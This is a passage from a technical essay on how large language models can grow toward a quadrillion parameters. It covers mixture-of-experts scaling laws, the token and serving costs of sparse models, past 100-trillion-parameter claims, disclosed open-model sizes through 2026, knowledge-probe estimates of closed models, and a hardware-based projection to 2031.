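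In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues enlarged the table of a model with 568 million active parameters to about 13 billion parameters, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The loss kept falling along a power law as the table grew, with no extra compute per token. The table doesn't have to fit in the AI chips' own memory, because the row numbers depend only on the text and the computer can fetch rows from ordinary memory before the model needs them. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed the model by less than 3 percent.

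A developer who only wanted a large parameter count could reach a quadrillion this way. At one byte per parameter, the table would need a petabyte of storage. But the model would also have to learn useful values for the entries during training. The largest table in the experiment had about 1,300 parameters per entry. At that size, a quadrillion parameters would make about 770 billion entries. If each token used one entry, 200 trillion tokens would use each entry 260 times on average. Common phrases make up most of any text, so most entries would be used far less often.

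### The 2022 scaling law for experts

A scaling law for sparse models needs at least two measures of size, while one for dense models can use just one. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) derived such a law for sparse models at DeepMind from 168 models. They took dense models of six sizes, replaced half of the feed-forward networks with between 2 and 512 experts, and sent each token to one expert per layer. They also compared three kinds of router. The simplest used a fixed rule rather than a learned one, dividing the token's vocabulary number by the number of experts and using the remainder to pick an expert. Models with this router still outperformed dense models, though it did worst of the three.

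Apart from an adjustment for very small and very large numbers of experts, the law is

log L = a × log N + b × log E + c × log N × log E + d

Here, N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts. For the best router, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. The slope of log L against log E is b + c × log N, so extra experts help less as the active model grows. The slope reaches zero when log N is 0.108/0.009 = 12, or at a trillion active parameters. With unrounded constants, Clark and colleagues put this point at 937 billion. For the other two routers, it was about 85 billion.

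The gain was large in small models. A model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts performed as well as a dense model with 55 million. Clark and colleagues recommended using 64 or 128 experts in models with up to 1.3 billion active parameters. According to the law, experts would add nothing above 937 billion active parameters, and no sparse model could outperform a dense model of that size.

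That limit came partly from the experiment's design, because every model trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. A model with 937 billion active parameters would have had only 0.14 tokens per parameter, too little text for extra capacity to help much. Clark and colleagues noted that the limit depended on the number of tokens and expected it to rise with more training. According to Abnar and colleagues, later work also attributed part of the decline to the experts' fixed size and found that sparse models could beat dense ones at any compute budget.

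### Sparsity with a fixed compute budget

Abnar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, let the amount of text vary. They trained models with compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, at seven levels of sparsity between 0 and 98 percent. Sparsity here is the share of experts that a token does not use, so 98 percent means one active expert in 50. They varied model size at each budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had, tuned the learning rate and other settings, and fitted a surface that predicts the loss from total size and sparsity.

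Abnar and colleagues found that the sparsest models reached the lowest loss at every compute budget. As sparsity increased, the optimal number of total parameters rose and the optimal number of active parameters fell. More total parameters give the model more capacity, and fewer active parameters leave compute for training on more tokens. They found no sign that the benefit of sparsity shrank as budgets grew.

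They summarized the results in one formula, in which N is the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens and S the sparsity:

L = 16,612/N^0.596 + 5,456/D^0.395 + 0.460 × (1 − S)^0.167 + 17.3/((1 − S)^0.160 × N^0.160) + 0.94

The first two terms and the last resemble those in the 2022 formula for dense models. The third term shrinks as the model becomes sparser. The fourth term depends almost entirely on the active parameters, since (1 − S) × N is roughly their number. The table shows the best split that the formula gives for 10^21 FLOP.

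| Sparsity ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 2.45 billion | 2.45 billion | 68 billion | 28 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 2.17 billion | 4.3 billion | 77 billion | 35 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 1.97 billion | 7.9 billion | 85 billion | 43 | 2.16 |
| 8 | 1.84 billion | 15 billion | 91 billion | 49 | 2.11 |
| 16 | 1.75 billion | 28 billion | 95 billion | 54 | 2.07 |
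| 32 | 1.69 billion | 54 billion | 99 billion | 58 | 2.03 |

By the same formula, a dense model would need about 5 times the compute to match the loss at a ratio of 8, and about 13 times to match the loss at 32. These figures are less certain than the trend. The formula explained 99 percent of the variation in loss among the models Abnar and colleagues used to fit it, but 68 percent among models with 98 percent sparsity, which they had left out to test it.

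This advantage depends on having enough memory for the extra parameters. If memory limits the total number of parameters, a sparser model has fewer active parameters, and beyond some point the loss rises. Abnar and colleagues found that, at most compute budgets, models with fewer than about 500 million total parameters did best when fully dense. For a given total size, the best model became denser as compute increased. But in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found that a mixture of experts can still use memory more efficiently than a dense model. They fitted one law to more than 280 dense and sparse training runs, with up to 5 billion total parameters.

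### How many more tokens a sparse model needs

The rise in tokens per active parameter matters for forecasts because it affects both model size and the amount of text needed. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates the increase from a plot in Abnar and colleagues' paper as about threefold at a ratio of 8 and sixfold at 32. The text of Abnar and colleagues' paper doesn't state those numbers, and its formula gives much smaller ones. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon later fitted a similar formula to their own runs, and it gives larger numbers.

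| Basis | Increase at a ratio of 8 | Increase at a ratio of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of Abnar and colleagues, 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Plot as read in *Slowdown After 2028* | 3 times | 6 times |
| Formula of Sarkar and colleagues, 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.6 times | 7.8 times |

The Amazon figures start from a dense model, which lies outside the range of that fit. Between ratios of 8 and 32, which the data cover, the formula gives a 2.1-fold rise in tokens per active parameter, close to the doubling in the essay's reading. Apple's formula gives a rise of only 20 percent over the same range. In all three estimates, a sparse model needs more text for each active parameter, but threefold and sixfold are middle values within a wide range.

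Sparsity makes the shortage of text worse. The essay multiplies Llama 3's 40 tokens per parameter by six to get 240 for a model with a total-to-active ratio of 32. A training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than all of unfiltered Common Crawl. A dense model at 40 tokens per parameter would need about 160 trillion.

### One budget, three models

Training a dense model of 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table below shows the effect on model size at that compute, using the threefold and sixfold increases for the sparse rows.

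| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Ratio of 8 | 60 | 580 billion | 4.6 trillion | 35 trillion |
| Ratio of 30 | 120 | 410 billion | 12 trillion | 49 trillion |

With the same compute, total parameters grow 12-fold from the first row to the last, while active parameters fall by more than half. If tokens per active parameter rise m-fold, the active count falls by a factor of √m, and the total is the active count times the sparsity ratio. At a ratio of 30, Apple's formula would give about 21 trillion total parameters and Amazon's about 11 trillion. The compute budget is more than 100,000 times the largest one in Apple's experiments, so the uncertainty is larger than the gap between these two estimates.

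Sparsity saves more compute when the total parameter count is fixed. If r is the sparsity ratio, a sparse model needs m/r² times the compute of a dense model with the same total. For a quadrillion total parameters, the 20-token rule gives 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP for a dense model. This falls to 5.6 × 10^30 FLOP at a ratio of 8 and 8 × 10^29 at a ratio of 30. A sparse design therefore brings the requirement back to roughly the 3 × 10^29 FLOP that the critic of the 2021 forecast calculated for a dense model, using a rule that has since been replaced.

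The model at a ratio of 30 would have 33 trillion active parameters and need 4 quadrillion tokens. That is a fifth of what the dense model needs, but still 20 times the 200 trillion unique tokens assumed earlier. A higher ratio would lower both requirements, and the compute rule sets no upper limit on it. The best size for a sparse model therefore depends on how high the ratio can go before more sparsity stops helping.

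### Whether the gains level off

Within the tested ranges, models have continued to improve as they became sparser. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) describes models with 2 to 256 experts per layer and a constant number in use, at compute budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The sparsest models, with 0.8 percent of their experts active, had the lowest loss at every budget. Sparsity also saved more compute as the budget grew, whereas the 2022 law showed the opposite trend. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, likewise finds that the best share of active parameters falls as the total grows.

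*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect this. In its error bound, the error added by having more experts to choose from grows only logarithmically with the number of experts and shrinks as the training set grows.

Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon trained models with up to 79 billion total parameters and found the same trend as far as their data went, which was 98.5 percent of parameters inactive, or a total-to-active ratio of 67. They did not claim that the trend would continue, because their formula contains a penalty that eventually outweighs the gain. The formula has the same form as Apple's, plus a factor for the size of the experts, but the term that depends on sparsity alone rises as models get sparser, whereas in Apple's fit it falls.

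Both formulas predict that sparser models do better within the range of the experiments, but their predictions differ outside it. Apple's predicts that loss keeps falling as sparsity increases if the number of active parameters stays the same. Amazon's, at 6 × 10^20 FLOP and with experts a quarter of the usual width, predicts the lowest loss at a ratio of about 200. In larger models the benefit of more total parameters shrinks but the penalty doesn't, so the best ratio falls. With a quadrillion total parameters, the best model under Amazon's formula would be almost dense. This isn't a credible forecast, since the data fix only combinations of most of the formula's constants, but it shows that runs below 10^22 FLOP can't establish the best ratio for a model of that size.

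Hardware imposes a limit sooner. Experts sit on different chips, so each layer has to send tokens to their experts and collect the results. When there are many experts, each receives only a few tokens at a time, and chips handle many small multiplications less efficiently than a few large ones. Sarkar and colleagues modeled both effects for a cluster of 512 Nvidia B200 chips and found that the sparsest models took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse ones in the comparison.

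They then chose the best model for 32 chips running for five days. The formula gave an optimum of 98.5 percent sparsity and 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP when it counted only arithmetic. The cluster could not deliver that much useful computation in five days for any model above 96 percent sparsity, a ratio of 25. The best model that could finish was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than that of the sparsest model given the same chips and time. A larger or faster cluster would have a different optimum, so these figures don't set a general limit. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* lists similar overheads and concludes that sparsity cannot increase indefinitely, although one research design already selects from more than a million tiny experts.

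Comparing models by loss may also overstate the benefit of sparsity. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with equal loss, sparser ones were worse at answering questions about a passage, possibly because they do less computation per token. On most other tests, sparsity made no difference at equal loss. Letting a model write out its reasoning may make up for some of the missing computation. On school mathematics problems, the one mixture of experts they tested gained more accuracy per extra word than would be expected of dense models with the same number of active parameters.

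*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a stronger effect. Greater sparsity kept improving performance on tasks that depend on memorized facts, but reasoning was best near 20 tokens per parameter and declined when the ratio fell too low. Among models with the same loss, those that used more experts per token also reasoned better. The paper recommends denser models when text is scarce. The example with 12 trillion total parameters and 49 trillion tokens has about four tokens per total parameter, and a quadrillion-parameter model trained once on 200 trillion tokens would have 0.2. On this evidence, such a model might store a lot of knowledge but reason less well than a denser model trained with the same compute.

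### The claims of 100 trillion parameters

Around the time of the 2021 forecast, several companies and research groups published parameter counts of tens of trillions or more. These counts referred to different things, but many readers took them as evidence that models of that size existed or soon would.

| Claim | Parameters | What the figure described | Training data | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
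| ZeRO-Infinity, Microsoft, 2021 | 32 trillion | A test of memory capacity | No full training run | All |
| Persia, Kuaishou, 2021 | 100 trillion | A speed test of a recommender system | Artificial data | A few table rows and a small network |
| BaGuaLu, Chinese researchers, 2022 | 174 trillion | The capacity of a supercomputer | No full training run | Some of the experts |
| Nvidia, 2021 | Over 100 trillion | A forecast for 2023 | None | Not stated |
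| Cerebras, 2021 | 120 trillion | The capacity of a machine | None | Not stated |
| GPT-4 rumor, 2021 to 2023 | 100 trillion | A model OpenAI had not yet released | 13 trillion tokens, by a later report | 280 billion, by the same report |

Microsoft demonstrated ZeRO-Infinity on 512 V100 chips with a 32-trillion-parameter model. The model was dense, so all of its parameters were active. The chips together sustained about 25 quadrillion operations per second. At that speed, training the model on the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 would take about 73 years.

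Persia is software for training recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user. Its developers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, put more than 99.99 percent of such a model's parameters in embedding tables, with rows for individual users and items. For each prediction, the system reads only the rows it needs and passes them to a small network. In a model with 100 trillion parameters, that network would have fewer than 10 billion. A test of Persia showed that a computer system can store and update 100 trillion parameters, but the model was not a language model, and its table entries took almost no computation.

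The BaGuaLu system trained mixture-of-experts models on China's new Sunway supercomputer. Its developers reported more than 10^18 operations per second on a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, and said the system could also train one with 174 trillion, about the number of synapses in a human brain. The abstract of their paper gives neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens for the larger model. A year at the reported speed would supply about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a dense model of that size on only 30 billion tokens, a tenth as many as GPT-3 was trained on. A mixture of experts with the same number of parameters could train on many more.

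The chip makers' figures were not based on existing models. In April 2021, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he expected models with more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023. That August, Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, announced a memory system that would let one of its machines handle 120 trillion parameters. Both companies sold hardware for large models, so they had an interest in predicting them.

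Cerebras also helped start the rumor about GPT-4. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told *Wired* that, from talking to OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have about 100 trillion parameters and to be several years away. In the months before the model's release, a picture spread online that showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4, labeled with 100 trillion parameters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the picture "complete bullshit" in an interview in January 2023.

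Training compute alone would not have ruled out the rumor. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That much compute could have trained a dense model of 100 trillion parameters on only 35 billion tokens, but a sparse model of the same size with few active parameters could have trained on trillions of tokens. Memory was the larger obstacle. One common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store its value, gradient and optimizer state. A hundred trillion parameters would therefore need 1.6 petabytes, enough to fill 20,000 80-gigabyte A100 chips. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the whole GPT-4 cluster at about 24,000 A100s.

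In July 2023, Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, reported that GPT-4 was a mixture of 16 experts with about 1.8 trillion total parameters, 280 billion of them active, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule then gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, though both figures may rely on the same leaks. If the report is right, GPT-4 had a sparsity ratio of about 6 and was trained on about 46 tokens per active parameter. The rumored size was more than 50 times GPT-4's reported total parameter count and about 350 times its active count.

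## Serving costs and the size of today's models

The scaling rules described so far minimize training compute. A developer also pays for compute whenever someone uses the model, and a popular model may process more text for its users than it did in training. Since the compute needed for each token is proportional to the number of active parameters, heavy use favors a smaller model trained for longer.

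### Adding the cost of use

Answering a question requires only the forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token, compared with 6N for training. Serving has therefore used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two costs together:

Total compute = 6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_serve

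D_serve is the number of tokens users send and receive over the model's lifetime. The developer chooses a target loss, then calculates which N and D_train reach it with the least total compute. This method assumes that the developer can predict demand before training, and that two models with the same loss attract the same demand.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. The table compares that model with a 7-billion-parameter model that reaches the same loss. The comparison uses the original 2022 constants, which Sardana and colleagues also used.

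| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 620 billion | 1.33 trillion |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Serving compute | 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Total | 10.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

The smaller model needs more than twice as much text and 16 percent more compute to train, but about half as much compute to run. After about 650 billion tokens of use, the compute saved in running it equals the extra compute used in training. Sardana and colleagues put the total saving at 17 percent. With the corrected constants, it would be about 28 percent, because both models would need much less training and serving would make up more of the total.

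The best model size depends heavily on demand. For a model that must match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and will process only 100 billion tokens in use, the calculated best size falls only slightly, to 6 billion parameters. For one that must match a 30-billion-parameter model and will process 10 trillion tokens, it falls to 13.6 billion parameters, with 2.84 times as much training text.

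Counting operations understates the cost of serving. A model generates its output one token at a time, so chips are idle most of the time while parameters load from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed in training but 1 percent when generating text. For a model of Chinchilla's quality that serves 2 trillion tokens, the usual compute-optimal size takes only 1.3 percent more operations than the size that needs the fewest, but it costs 36 percent more than the cheapest size.

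### Evidence from overtrained models

These recommendations involve overtraining, which means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. To test whether the extra text keeps helping, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling as they added tokens, but only the smallest model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others stopped at 1,000 or fewer.

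As compute increased, the loss also fell at nearly the same rate across ratios from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues report that Gadre and colleagues likewise found reliable scaling laws in about 100 models at ratios from 20 to 640.

The 2022 formula predicts less accurately how much the extra text improves a model. When Sardana and colleagues fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the gains at higher ratios. Even when fitted to all the runs, it poorly matched the longest training of the smallest model. The 7-billion-parameter model in the example is at 190 tokens per parameter, so it would probably need somewhat more than 1.33 trillion tokens.

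Developers overtrain large models too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). That is about 480 tokens per active parameter, compared with the earlier compute-optimal estimate of 120 for a model this sparse. At a ratio of 120, the same compute would have trained a model with about 64 billion active parameters.

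### The shrinkage after GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024) estimated that the leading models had shrunk by roughly an order of magnitude since GPT-4. Erdil put OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 200 billion total parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion, compared with the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4. If the earlier growth had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then.

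Neither company had published a size, so Erdil worked from prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for the later GPT-4 Turbo, and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo reached about 55 tokens a second, and GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Erdil modeled how fast and how cheaply Nvidia H200 chips could run smaller versions of GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though he warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. The evidence from open models was firmer. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

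The first of Erdil's four main reasons was growth in demand. Before ChatGPT, developers chose model sizes to save training compute. Then so many people started using the models that serving became a large part of the cost. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both included a 70-billion-parameter model, but the training data grew from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, so training compute rose about 7.5-fold with no increase in size. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The move from the 2020 scaling law to the 2022 rule reduced sizes further, but that could happen only once.

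He did not expect the shrinkage to continue. He gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60 percent chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold in size over three years.

### Long reasoning and reinforcement learning

Erdil's other two reasons were synthetic training data and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In his illustration, a model generates ten reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, which multiplies the output by eleven. If total demand in the earlier example rose elevenfold, from 2 to 22 trillion tokens, the cheapest model would have about 4 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. It would train on roughly a thousand tokens per parameter. At that ratio the formula overestimates the benefit of extra text, so the best size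 is probably somewhat larger.

Reinforcement learning adds to this pressure because the model also has to generate answers during training. Each token in those answers takes about eight operations per active parameter, so a model with half as many active parameters can train on twice as many answers with the same compute. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model without changing its size. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on a test of programming tasks from 28 to 41 percent.

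Factual knowledge, however, favors larger models. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but not the year in which an obscure museum opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested open models on 1,400 factual questions and found that a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Turning on reasoning added an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. Among models of the same size, newer ones gained an estimated 0.13 points a month, which Li could not distinguish from zero. By contrast, models have needed fewer parameters each year to reach the same level of reasoning.

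In sparse models, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count did. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique by two researchers who reran Li's analysis, cautions that part of this difference is because most of the active counts are close together. If the result holds, a developer who wants cheap reasoning and broad knowledge has good reason to build a model with many parameters in total but few active ones. However, some of the experiments on sparsity found that reasoning suffers when a model has too little training text for its total size.

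Erdil also expected better hardware to favor larger models again, because a small model given a long time to reason may lose track of its reasoning or miss patterns needed to solve a hard problem. These arguments give the direction of each effect but not the best model size.

### Sizes disclosed by late 2026

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters, so they usually disclose how many there are. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (July 2026) described K3 as the largest open-weight model to date.

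The figures below for Kimi K2 and two other models also come from their developers. They appear in documentation by Mistral (2025) and in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) gives Meta's figures for Muse Spark Open. The figures for DeepSeek R1 come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

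| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.8 | July 2026 (preview) | 2.4 trillion | – | – | Xinhua |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – | – | Li |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 19 | Stanciuc |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 | *Kimi K2* |
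| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 19 | Mint |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16 | Mistral |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* |
| K2-Horizon-375B | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 | *K2-Horizon* |

Larger planned models don't belong in the table until they exist. For example, in July 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) repeated a report that the Chinese company MiniMax was building a model with 2.7 trillion parameters.

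Open models have grown again in total size since Erdil wrote. The largest of the leading open models was then Meta's dense Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has seven times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1, and about 1.6 times as many as GPT-4 reportedly had.

Active size has not recovered in the same way. Kimi K3 uses about a quarter as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 and a little over a third of GPT-4's reported 280 billion. Every active count in the table is smaller than GPT-3's 175 billion. Developers have added stored parameters while keeping the computation per token low, as expected given the cost of serving.

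### What companies say about closed models

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading closed models. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* lists the model's architecture and parameter count as undisclosed. In its announcement, OpenAI said that larger, more capable models are often slower to serve, but that GPT-5.5 takes no longer per token than GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have been hinting that GPT-5.5 is larger, but it did not say so.

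Price is a poor guide to the size of a model whose developer hasn't disclosed it. Kimi K3 has twice as many active parameters as Mistral's Large 4 but costs about seven times as much, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $2.10. Speed is not a much better guide, because it also depends on the hardware and on how many users share it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists Kimi K3 at 32.9 tokens a second, while *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists it at 62.

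### Estimating size from knowledge

Li proposed a measure that doesn't depend on prices or hardware. Earlier experiments had suggested that a network can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more facts must have more parameters. The method has four steps:

1. Collect 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from common knowledge to the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of rarely cited computer scientists.
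2. Score open models of known size on the questions.
3. Fit a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of the parameter count.
4. Score a closed model and read off the size at which the line reaches that score.

The first version of the paper, in April 2026, used 89 open models and estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The figure spread quickly online. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* then identified two faults that together had inflated the estimate more than sixfold.

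One fault was in the scoring, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess wrongly on hard questions, so their scores in the hard tiers should have been negative, but the software raised them to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This made small models score too well, so the line rose by only about 15 points for each tenfold increase in size, and a high score corresponded to an enormous model. Without the floor at zero, the line rose by about 28 points.

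The other fault was that about 130 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, mostly because several researchers or places shared a name. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The critics did not believe that number either, and cited it as evidence that the method was unreliable.

Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he and an AI agent had produced the paper in about four days without outside review, and that "no single point estimate is honest". His recalculations for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty, the floor and the choice of open models. He later revised the paper. He dropped the penalty and 89 doubtful questions, and fitted the line to 93 models.

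| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Total parameters | 90 percent prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Critics' correction | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

All three intervals include the range from 3.2 to 8.3 trillion parameters, but this overlap is weaker support than it seems because the estimates share most of their data. Each interval also reflects only how far the open models scatter around one line, not the uncertainty from the choice of scoring rule. Li also warns that above a trillion parameters, the revised line is based on only two open models.

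Models of known size provide a better check. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but the first version estimated 3.1 trillion and the correction 680 billion. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion. The first version estimated 589 billion for V3 and 424 billion for R1, and the correction estimated 564 billion for V3 and 760 billion for R1. Estimates for two models of the same size can evidently differ by more than a third because of how their developers trained them after the initial stage.

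Refusals also lower the estimates. The revised paper puts Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning, at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer model's tendency to decline to answer when uncertain, which lowers its score even if it stores as much knowledge. The estimates are therefore lower bounds for models that often decline to answer.

The test doesn't clearly confirm Erdil's account of the shrinkage. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent and GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent. On the revised line, that makes GPT-4o about 1.6 times smaller than GPT-4, while Erdil estimated eight times. Li's first version put GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters, and Erdil put it at 200 billion. The figures are compatible given the error in both methods, but how much closed models have shrunk remains uncertain.

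### The distance to a quadrillion

Kimi K3, the largest model of disclosed size, would have to grow about 360-fold to reach a quadrillion total parameters. GPT-5.5 would have to grow 34-fold even if it had 29 trillion parameters, the top of the widest interval for its size. Li's first version gave one higher estimate, 41 trillion for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but he had used that model's answers to sort the questions by difficulty, which inflated its score. The critics' correction lowered the estimate to 4.7 trillion, and Li left the model out of his revised estimates.

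A dense quadrillion-parameter model would take about 9,600 times as much compute per token as Kimi K3. A model of the same size with a sparsity ratio of 30 would take about 320 times as much. Erdil estimated that 2024 hardware could serve a version of GPT-4 with about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second for $3,000 per million output tokens. If cost rose in proportion to size, a quadrillion-parameter model would cost $30,000 per million output tokens. A 500-token answer would then cost $15, compared with less than a cent from Kimi K3.

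Erdil thought that models of 100 trillion parameters would already cost nearly as much as hiring a person for the same task. He speculated that most customers would do better with models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason for longer.

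## A 2026 projection of a quadrillion parameters by 2031

In 2026, the forecaster who proposed splitting a data shortfall equally between model size and repetition published a year-by-year projection of the largest AI models. In the projection, total parameters rise from about 10 trillion in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031. All the models are sparse, and the 2031 model uses only 48 trillion parameters per token.

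For each year, the projection compares the largest model that current hardware can run at a useful speed with the size that the available training compute favors. The smaller of the two is the forecast.

### How memory limits model size

AI chips keep a model's parameters in stacks of very fast memory beside the processor. Nvidia connects groups of chips closely enough that they work almost as one machine. Its current Oberon rack joins 72 chips, and its planned Kyber rack joins 144. A mixture-of-experts model sends every token to several experts in every layer, so the forecaster assumes all the experts in a layer must sit within one such system. A model too large for one system can run on several if each holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next, but every added system makes each token take longer.

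The forecaster works out how many systems a model can use:

1. Each user should receive up to 80 tokens a second.
2. The model guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, so each pass through the network yields three tokens. A pass can then take 37.5 milliseconds.
3. Half of the memory holds parameters. The other half holds a cache of results from the text so far, which saves the model from reprocessing it for every token.
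4. If reading a system's whole memory takes T milliseconds, reading the parameters on n systems takes n × T/2. Each system works on only 1/n of the users at a time and reads only their part of the cache, which adds T/2 over the whole pass.

The number of systems n must therefore satisfy

(n + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

At four bits per parameter, half of a system's memory can hold one parameter for every byte of its total memory. The limit on total parameters is n times that number. The forecaster assumes companies need about a year after a system's release to install enough units.

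| Year | System | Memory | Time to read it | Systems per model | Limit on total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 13.8 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
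| 2028 | Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | Feynman, eight joined Kyber racks | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1.7 quadrillion |
| 2030 | Later Feynman, eight joined Kyber racks | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4 | 2.9 quadrillion |

Memory speed matters as much as capacity. A Rubin rack has the same amount of memory as a GB300 rack but reads it almost three times faster, so a model can use four racks instead of one.

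The calculation behind these limits leaves out delays in the network and in the arithmetic, so real speeds would be lower, perhaps 60 tokens a second. Storing parameters in eight bits would halve every limit, while a slower target speed would raise them. At 40 tokens a second, a model could use ten Kyber racks with Rubin Ultra chips and have 1.1 quadrillion parameters.

### Training compute by year

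The forecaster estimates training compute from electric power. The largest training run uses 300 megawatts for a 2026 model, 3 gigawatts for a 2028 model and 11 gigawatts for a 2031 model. Each run lasts three months, uses 8-bit arithmetic and achieves 40 percent of the chips' peak speed.

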